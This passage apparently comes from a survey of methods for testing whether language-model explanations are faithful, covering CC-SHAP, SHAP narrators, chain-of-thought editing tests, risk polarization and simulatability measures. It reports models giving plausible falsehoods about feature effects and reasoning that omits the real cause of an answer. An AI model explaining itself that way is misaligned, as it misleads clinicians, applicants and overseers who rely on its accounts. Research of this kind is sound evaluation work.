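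CC-SHAP = Σ *aⱼeⱼ* / ( √Σ*aⱼ*² × √Σ*eⱼ*² ).

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the inputs' contributions to the answer and their contributions to the explanation. It is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the chest-pain patient, suppose the ambulance, ECG and age contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0, 0.6 and 0.4 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then about 0.30.

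Parcalabescu and Frank ran this comparison on 11 open models, all now old. Average scores on the three tasks in their main results ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the models generally used the input quite differently for their answers than for their explanations. Each example took around four minutes to run.

Their view that a faithful explanation must have similar contributions seems too strict. Suppose a model truthfully writes that the patient's cholesterol made no difference. The cholesterol value helps produce that sentence but contributes nothing to the answer, so the true sentence lowers the score. CC-SHAP also doesn't measure the explanation's meaning, so an explanation could score well without mentioning the ambulance.

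Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a good CC-SHAP score, like a good score on earlier tests, shows only that a model is consistent with itself, not that its explanations are faithful. They also argue that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's inner workings than tests that compare answers before and after an edit. This description is generous, since Shapley values also come from comparing outputs while parts of the input are hidden.

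Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP can identify a faithful explanation when the tester already knows which explanation is faithful. They edited the information stored in a model to produce two versions that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions might answer that Rihanna is not a singer, one because it was edited to represent her as a researcher and the other because it was edited to represent her as a lawyer. A good measure should give the "researcher" explanation a higher score for the first version than for the second.

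CC-SHAP chose correctly in 32% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task, while guessing would give 50%. Both extremes come from a task about capital cities, where the researchers' check suggests that attempts to alter the models' beliefs often failed. On the other three tasks, the range was 47% to 60%, which is so close to chance that a hospital could learn very little from the measure.

### When the language model only describes the attributions

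In many systems, the language model explains another model's prediction rather than its own. A statistical model predicts the risk, SHAP computes the attributions, and the language model puts them into words. A tester can then check the text against the table of attributions to see whether it gives each feature the right value, direction and rank.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) made these checks for 400 people whom statistical models had marked for an unfavourable decision about credit, promotion, schooling or law-school admission. Five language models described the three most important features in each case. They nearly always copied the values correctly, but their accuracy on direction ranged from 71% (GPT-4o mini) to 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

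In 86% of the direction errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. It also told some employees who had outside job offers that they had few offers, which fitted the refusal better. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. An applicant who believed one might try to change a feature that had helped them.

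Checking only whether the narrative mentions the important features would miss these errors. *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, reports that its narratives cover 94% of the total attribution, but a narrative could mention every factor and still give the wrong direction of effect for half of them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a better check. A program extracts the stated values, directions and ranks, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction.

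### Tests the patient never had

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested narrators on incomplete patient records. The predictor estimates whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records and hid the results of every combination of four costly tests: MRI, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid and genotype. Restoring a hidden result then showed how much it would have changed the prediction.

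Some errors arose before a language model had written anything. When a test is missing, the predictor uses a substitute, such as an average value, and the attribution method can assign credit to that substitute. Under five common ways of handling missing data, missing tests received 12% to 23% of the total attribution, and 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. Part of this credit may be legitimate, since the fact that nobody ordered a test can be informative.

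Three small open models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then wrote 51,200 reports under four kinds of instruction.

| Instructions | Open models: missing tests acknowledged | Open models: correct claims about whether a missing test would matter | Claude: missing tests acknowledged | Claude: correct claims about whether a missing test would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of available tests only | 48% | 39% | 90% | 17% |
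| Missing tests named | 88% | 27% | 88% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 41% | 95% | 82% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back | 84% | 69% | 95% | 99.9% |

The claims about missing tests matter because a doctor might use them to decide which test to order next. But an attribution table doesn't show how a missing result would change the prediction, so the narrators' claims were guesses.

The 99.9% is less impressive because the checker compared each claim with the hidden result and told Claude why a claim had failed. A real patient who hasn't had the scan has no hidden result to check against. A hospital could instead run the predictor with a range of plausible scan results and report how often the risk changes substantially. Kamalov likewise recommends getting these statements from the predictor rather than the narrator.

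The automatic checker also missed most errors about direction. A language model annotated 50 of the open models' reports, and a physician confirmed its findings. In 27 of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the attributions or misstated a fact about the patient, and the checker had flagged none. Kamalov therefore used language models to judge a larger sample. The open models' claims about direction were right 86% to 88% of the time under every kind of instruction. Claude made two errors in 4,228 claims.

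Even an accurate description of a feature attribution table repeats any errors in the table. If the table attributes part of a risk prediction to a scan the patient never had, the description will mislead the doctor.

### When attributions are a poor reference

Kamalov's study also shows how much SHAP attributions can depend on the baseline, the case or group of cases with which SHAP compares the patient. When the predictor replaced missing tests with average values and the baseline was also the average, the missing tests received exactly zero attribution because the substituted values were identical to the baseline. With the same predictor but a sample of real patients as the baseline, those tests received 17.8% of the attribution.

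Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a model adds one percentage point of risk for every $1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes $20,000. The debt raises the risk by 5 points relative to an average applicant, who owes $15,000, but lowers it by 10 points relative to an average refused applicant, who owes $30,000. An explanation that cites "high debt" agrees with the first attribution and contradicts the second, so a tester has to know which comparison the explanation is based on.

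Correlated features cause a different problem. In the companion loan study, the data included a credit grade from A to G and a sub-grade from A1 to G5, which contains the grade. In LightGBM, a conventional statistical model, the sub-grade was nearly five times as important as the grade (0.062 against 0.013), whereas in Gemma the grade was more important (0.079 against 0.046). If Gemma cited the sub-grade as its main reason, it would be wrong under a strict comparison of ranks, even though the sub-grade includes the same information in more detail.

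SHAP may also replace a loan's grade while keeping its sub-grade, which can produce an impossible loan, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G5. The tester could avoid this by filling in only grades that fit the sub-grade, but then a model that uses only the sub-grade would appear to use the grade as well. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, notes that faithfulness varies significantly with such choices.

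Some systems make this problem worse by constructing features that overlap. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) predict poor pain control from pain scores at four and eight hours, plus the average of the two scores and the difference between them. Their "SHAP-inspired" method shuffles one feature at a time, so it can pair two scores of 4 with an average of 8. Despite the name, this is one-at-a-time ablation, a poor choice for features that overlap this much. A language model then turns the results into advice for clinicians.

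SHAP may be less reliable about the direction of a feature's effect than about its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment on 116 features inside a language model. In one set-up, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the effects of changing the features directly, but the directions it assigned had no detectable relationship with those effects. The result may not carry over to input features, such as the entries in a loan application.

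When the model's explanation and SHAP differ on whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, that is a good reason to edit the feature and check. For example, if Gemma's explanation is that a borrower's high debt counted against them, but SHAP shows it counting in their favor, the tester can lower the debt in that application, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the predicted risk rises or falls.

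## Changing the written reasoning and watching the risk score

A tester who lowers the debt in a loan application learns whether the debt affects the model's risk score. When the model writes its reasoning before giving the score, the tester can also keep the application the same and edit the reasoning, for instance by changing "the debt is high" to "the debt is low" and letting the model continue. If the score changes, the model used what it had written. But this doesn't show what led the model to write it, and the score can depend heavily on an explanation that leaves out the real cause.

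### Four edits from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed four edits to a model's written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and many later studies have adapted them. The 2023 experiments used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was usually three to six sentences long.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
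|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer | The model didn't need the rest | The later sentences contributed |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it | The model relied on the text |
| Paraphrase the beginning and let the model continue | The content matters more than the wording | The wording carries information or affects how the model continues |
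| Replace the reasoning with dots | The model didn't need the content | The content contributed |

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%.

The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model already answered 82–96% of those science questions correctly without reasoning, so it had little need for reasoning there. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the large one on seven of the eight sets.

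Replacing the written reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, a post-hoc explanation can still be accurate.

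### Newer measurements

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made small reasoning models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures combine very different tasks. The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed for about half of the multiple-choice questions.

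The effect of written reasoning on the answer also seems to depend on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On general-knowledge questions, early answers were accurate well before a second model could predict the final answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, early answers were much less accurate and improved as the reasoning progressed. The contrast was clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for gpt-oss-120b. A risk classifier's reasoning might similarly affect its scores for borderline patients but hardly change them for obvious ones, so a tester should report the two groups separately.

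Inserted mistakes have become harder to interpret because reasoning models often catch them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edits to the reasoning of nine models, and the models usually still reached the right answer. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Its answer didn't change, but the inserted text clearly affected its reasoning, so a tester has to read the continuation as well as compare the answers. The answer may also stay the same because the model never used the altered step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that most errors in the reasoning it analysed played no part in deriving the final answer.

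Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident tone. Three of them wrote about 60% less. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore not good evidence that the original wording contained a hidden code.

In medicine, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupting the reasoning of open models typically left accuracy unchanged. The question was still in the prompt, so the models could have solved it again. Accuracy can also stay the same if an edit corrects as many answers as it spoils.

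Their main measure comes from editing the question. When they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the open models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning never mentioned the new detail in 72.9% of such edits. The researchers treat this as evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the case.

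That conclusion is too strong. Clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they checked. If a patient's new age makes no difference to the answer, a faithful explanation need not mention it. Meditron-7B had by far the best score on this measure, but its accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing.

### Editing a checklist

A checklist can make clear what answer should follow from an edit, which is often unclear when the reasoning is a paragraph. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate work into an answer. In one task, the model marks which parts of a chemistry answer are correct, and the marks add up to a grade. They edited the intermediate work and checked whether the model's new answer followed from the edited version.

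They report that on three of the four tasks, about 20 percentage points separate models' consistency before the edit from a stricter score, which requires consistency both before and after. The stricter score can never be higher, so random slips alone would create a gap. It is fairer to compare the two rates directly, averaged over the 12 models:

| Task | Answers that follow from the model's own work | Answers that follow from the edited work |
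|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Tracing computer code | 46% | 30% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% |

The fall is still substantial for code, from 74% to 17% for the largest Qwen model. A model that can work out the result from the code itself may ignore the edited steps.

An engineer using the machine-safety table could have the same problem. The engineer might correct "scarcely avoidable" to "avoidable" in the model's notes and still get the old risk level. Somov and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a software tool that calculated the answer. Iyenghar recommends a similar design.

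### Risk scores pushed to the extremes

A hospital needs graded risk scores to decide which patients to see first, and written reasoning can make a model's scores lose that gradation. In the preliminary study for TRIAGE, Jang and colleagues asked two open models whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They measured confidence as the probability of the more likely answer.

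When the models answered directly, their confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. When they wrote their reasoning first, it was concentrated near 1. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998. The researchers call this risk polarization. It leaves almost no meaningful difference in confidence between patients with the same predicted outcome.

In total, 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's explanations and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die". The verdict comes immediately before the model's answer, so the answer does little more than repeat it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave accuracy within two percentage points of keeping all of it.

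The uncertainty hasn't disappeared. If *r* is the written reasoning, then

P(HIGH | case) = Σ over *r* of P(*r* | case) × P(HIGH | case, *r*).

Suppose that 80% of the explanations for the chest-pain patient conclude that the risk is high, and the model then gives HIGH a probability of 0.9998. The other 20% conclude that the risk is low, and the model then gives HIGH a probability of 0.0002. The average is still 0.80, but any single run gives a score near 0 or 1 because the uncertainty is now in which explanation the model writes.

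Jang and colleagues show two explanations that gpt-oss-120b wrote for the same patient. In one, the model listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while in the other it listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival.

Closing verdicts can't fully explain the high confidence, because 28.3% of gpt-oss-120b's explanations didn't have one and its confidence was at least 0.9998 for every patient. The researchers also blame one-sided reasoning. They told the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes and used the share of ten responses predicting death as the risk score. These changes reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, from 0.236 to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b and from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3-14B.

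Polarization can also spoil an editing test. If a tester deletes a sentence about failing kidneys but leaves "likely to die" at the end, the score will probably stay near 1 even if the kidneys led the model to that verdict. The tester should also delete everything after the edited sentence, let the model continue, and repeat this many times.

### Evidence for both outcomes, with no verdict

TRIAGE makes the model write the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately. Next comes a heading for the final decision, followed by a single token for the outcome, with no summary or verdict in between. The risk score is the probability of that token.

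To teach a small Qwen model this format, the researchers had a larger model assume each outcome in turn and list the supporting evidence in the patient's record. They trained the small model on these lists, in both orders, together with the real outcomes. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that led to higher scores for patients with the outcome than for patients without it. This stage also trained the probability of the final token directly.

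The table gives averages over five datasets. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the scores identify the patients who die or develop sepsis. TimeCAP is the strongest earlier method based on a language model.

| Method | AUPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCAP | 49.1 | 0.219 |
| TRIAGE, first stage only | 55.3 | 0.180 |
| TRIAGE, both stages | 57.4 | 0.038 |

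The best specialised model without explanations, GRU-D, had an AUPRC of 55.5, so TRIAGE gave explanations without losing accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the second stage. Leaving out the verdict may be necessary for graded scores, but these results don't suggest it is enough.

The researchers also checked faithfulness by erasing from the record the measurements cited as evidence for the predicted outcome. This changed the predictions far more than erasing the same number of values at random, so the predictions did depend on the cited evidence.

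An explanation in this format can still leave out important causes. The larger model listed evidence that would support a given outcome, which may differ from the evidence that influenced the small model's prediction. If the small model also used arrival by ambulance, both lists could omit it. A doctor also can't see from the lists how the model weighed them against each other.

### When the model uses its reasoning but the reasoning omits the cause

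Suppose again that arrival by ambulance leads the model to describe the chest-pain patient's ECG in alarming terms, and that this description leads it to answer HIGH. Cutting or altering the description changes the answer, so the reasoning passes those tests even though it never mentions the ambulance.

A tester can separate the two steps by collecting reasoning written with and without the ambulance in the record, then pairing each set with each version of the record. With invented numbers, the HIGH rates might be:

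| | Reasoning written with the ambulance in the record | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Record includes the ambulance** | 80% | 32% |
| **Record omits the ambulance** | 78% | 30% |

Changing the reasoning moves the HIGH rate by 48 points, while changing the record moves it by only 2. The ambulance therefore affects the label almost entirely through the written reasoning, which mentions only the ECG and age. If the numbers were reversed, the model would hardly be using its reasoning. The explanation is unfaithful either way because it leaves out the ambulance.

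The same explanation can fail one test and pass another. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed a cue test because they didn't mention the cue, and replaced them with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the explanation passed this second test.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties of faithful reasoning. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the written reasoning and *A* the answer.

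- **Sufficiency:** H(*A* | *C*) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who reads only the reasoning should be able to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so the prompt should say little more about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

For example, if a reader of the reasoning gives HIGH a probability of 0.95, the entropy is

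−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20,

compared with 0.69 if the reader has no idea which answer to expect.

The researchers argue that faithful reasoning needs all three properties, but reasoning can have all three and still omit the cause. For example, "The ECG is worrying, so the risk is HIGH" is enough to predict the answer. The text is necessary because the model copies the verdict from it. It is also complete under this definition, because the record adds almost nothing once the reader knows the verdict. In the table above, changing the record while keeping the reasoning fixed moved the HIGH rate by only 2 points. The ambulance had already influenced the reasoning, which did not mention it.

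Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model that reads the reasoning. They try two methods for the other two properties. The first blocks the model from reading either the prompt or the reasoning when it answers, then uses KL divergence to measure how far the answer probabilities move. The second uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each token.

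To validate these measures, they compared two models on questions where a cue had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity incorrectly ranked DeepSeek higher.

In another experiment, the KL measure of completeness became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer. Risk polarization makes a model almost certain, so this measure is a poor choice for a risk classifier that reasons before answering.

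The validation is encouraging but weak. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The gradient measure of necessity also sums sensitivity over all the reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning might score higher just because it has more tokens.

### When only the answer and a summary are visible

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, and most of the editing tests require restarting the model from altered reasoning. A hospital using a commercial model may have only the model's answer and a summary of its reasoning. The summary may leave out steps, so editing it is not the same as editing the reasoning. A tester could paste an altered summary into a new prompt, but this would show how the model responds to that text rather than how it used its original reasoning.

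If the service lets users reduce or switch off reasoning, the hospital can compare the risk scores with and without it. Lanham and colleagues found that this comparison predicted the results of their fuller tests well, in which they cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The comparison shows whether reasoning affects the scores, but not whether the summary describes that reasoning accurately.

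The hospital could also split the task into two requests. In the first, the model would write the evidence for each outcome. In the second, it would receive the record and that evidence and give a score. Testers could edit the evidence between the requests to learn how much it affects the score, even if the model also does some reasoning they can't see during the second request.

A separate open model can read the summary and try to predict the answer. If it can't, the summary gives too little support for the answer, although success may only mean that the summary contains a verdict. Jia and colleagues warn against using a reference model this way to measure whether the reasoning was necessary, because the result may show only whether the reference model needed it.

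Another check is whether the answer follows from the visible reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers and found that 434 couldn't be derived from the reasoning shown. Some of that reasoning was a provider's summary, so the original might have included the missing steps.

With an open model, testers can compare the full reasoning with the explanation in the reply. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for replies that contradicted the reasoning, justified a guess or left out something that had influenced the answer. They found these mismatches more often when they told models to skip or shorten their reasoning. A hospital that shortens a model's reasoning to save money should therefore test its explanations again.

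When the reasoning is hidden, the tester can still use ablation and check whether the summary mentions each concept whose removal changes the risk score.

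## Predicting the model's other decisions from its explanation

An explanation of one prediction also suggests how the model will judge similar cases. If a model writes that the chest-pain patient is at high risk because of the ECG and age, a doctor would expect the same label for a patient with the same ECG and age who came by taxi. In the invented case, the model labels that patient LOW in 70% of runs, so the explanation leads the doctor to a wrong prediction.

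Simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or a second language model, can predict the model's decisions on other cases. If the explanation is faithful, the observer should predict better with it than without it. The test needs no gold labels because the observer predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Early tests asked the observer to predict the model's answer to the same case that the explanation was about. An explanation that only stated the answer could therefore score well, as it could on the measures that Chan and colleagues examined. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their observer was T5, which predicted each answer from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. They counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict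 the answer from it alone. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the case improved T5's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of these two gains.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90 cases, seeing the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, and on the other ten it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. The average gain over all 100 cases is 17 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points.

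T5 correctly predicted 99.97% of one system's answers about pairs of sentences when given the system's explanations, but the explanations' adjusted score was only 4.3 points. On commonsense questions, human-written explanations had an adjusted score of 14.7 points, and the best system's explanations scored 10.3.

This fix still has problems. About 97% of the human explanations for the sentence pairs leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half of the score. Within the leaking group, an explanation that repeats the label still earns credit. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer for 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

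### Asking about a different case

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem by asking the observer to predict the model's answers to different inputs. They call this counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

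For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. They measured

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer.

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, which are both old models now. It was nearly the same whether the explanation came before or after the answer. To check the measure, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that are clearly wrong about the model. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (a correlation of 0.012).

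The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the annotators would have been right without the explanation. If they could have reached 75% from the original answer alone, the explanations added little. The test also discarded about 40% of the questions. An annotator might reasonably decide that an explanation citing the ECG and age implies nothing about a patient who comes by taxi. The test would then discard that question and miss the most dangerous omission in the chest-pain case.

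### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues, who argued that cue tests lose their usefulness as models improve, added the missing comparison and kept every question. Their test works as follows:

1. The model under test judges a case and explains its answer.
2. The tester selects a similar case from the same dataset.
3. A predictor model sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the second answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
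4. The model under test judges the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. If accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, NSG is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. NSG is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged, and negative if they lower it.

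Six of the seven datasets were tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and employees leaving their jobs. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. Pairing existing rows avoids describing impossible patients. When the researchers tried the single-concept edits that Matton and colleagues use, they got a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40.

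The seventh dataset contained dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs. A program generated the car dilemmas, and the employee data are synthetic, so only 5,000 of the 7,000 pairs come from records of real people.

### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of pairs for which all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation.

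| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

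Among the six Qwen models, NSG rose with every increase in size, while the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation in the reply helped predictors more than the full reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long. This is encouraging for a hospital that sees only the reply.

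NSG depended more on the type of case than on which of the larger models was used. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so predictors did considerably better without its explanations. A model's overall NSG can therefore hide a task on which its explanations make predictions less accurate.

High simulatability also didn't require accurate predictions. None of the 18 models classified more than 68% of the diabetes cases correctly, although that dataset had the highest NSG. Explanations of answers the models gave with high stated confidence raised predictor accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for the rare low-confidence answers, even though the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% against 68%).

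### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict the model's other decision incorrectly after reading it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from about 6% to 15%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

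The explanation clearly misleads in that example, but the measure's name is too strong. The measure counts any case in which the predictors were wrong with the explanation, even though they may have been equally wrong without it. A better measure would count only cases in which the explanation changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

To find out where these failures occurred, the researchers calculated a relative risk for each feature:

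RR = P(all wrong | the feature differs) / P(all wrong | the feature is the same).

In the breast cancer data, failures were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The degree of malignancy, which had the greatest influence on the models' answers, had a relative risk of about 1. In the income data, education had the highest relative risk, about 1.4 in the paper's text and 1.60 in a figure. Occupation had a relative risk of 1.25 in the text and 1.29 in the figure. Race, sex and age were all close to 1.

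Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use relevant features, and are not hiding social bias. The averages fit this conclusion, but an average near 1 doesn't rule out bias in individual cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of one explanation of an income prediction, then changed its answer for a person who differed in both. A tester would have to change the two features one at a time to find out which one mattered.

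### The ceiling set by the model's own randomness

No observer can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same case. If a classifier answers HIGH in 80% of runs, even someone who knows this and always predicts HIGH will be wrong 20% of the time.

To measure this limit, the researchers ran two models repeatedly on every second case and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always chose the model's most common answer. The ideal predictor's NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSGs were 35.6% and 34.9%. Qwen's explanations therefore provided about 46% of the achievable gain and Gemma's about 38%, although their measured NSGs were almost equal.

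Randomness explains roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Unfaithful explanations account for only part of the rest, because a predictor can also misread an accurate explanation, and an explanation of one patient may not cover what is different about the next.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

The gains might depend little on which model wrote the explanation, since any sensible account of why a patient probably has heart disease could help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

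| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations improved predictions more than another model's explanations did in every model family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the other model's explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. About 28% of predictions were wrong without an explanation, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG amounts to one extra correct prediction in every 80 to 200.

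One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position. A second employee had the same salary and position but had been there longer and had more education, and GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay. All five predictors anticipated this when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

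Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning models have information about their own decisions that an outsider can't get from their answers. Part of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that a model can read when it writes its explanation. But hidden reasoning can't explain all of it, because the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning, and GPT-5.2 kept its advantage with reasoning switched off. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that models learned facts about themselves during training.

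An even simpler possibility is that a model learned in training that short tenure matters a great deal, and this affects both its predictions and what it writes about employees. The explanation would then fit the prediction without the model having examined how it made that prediction. The swap test shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but not how that information got there.

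Other research also suggests that most of the benefit of reading a model's explanation carries over to predicting other models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers.

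In one of their examples, the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, according to the reasoning, and the second question was when that office was founded. Knowing that the office isn't mentioned helps predict any competent model's answer.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. A fixed template naming the sentence with the largest computed attribution raised it by 10 to 17.

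### Who predicts, and which cases

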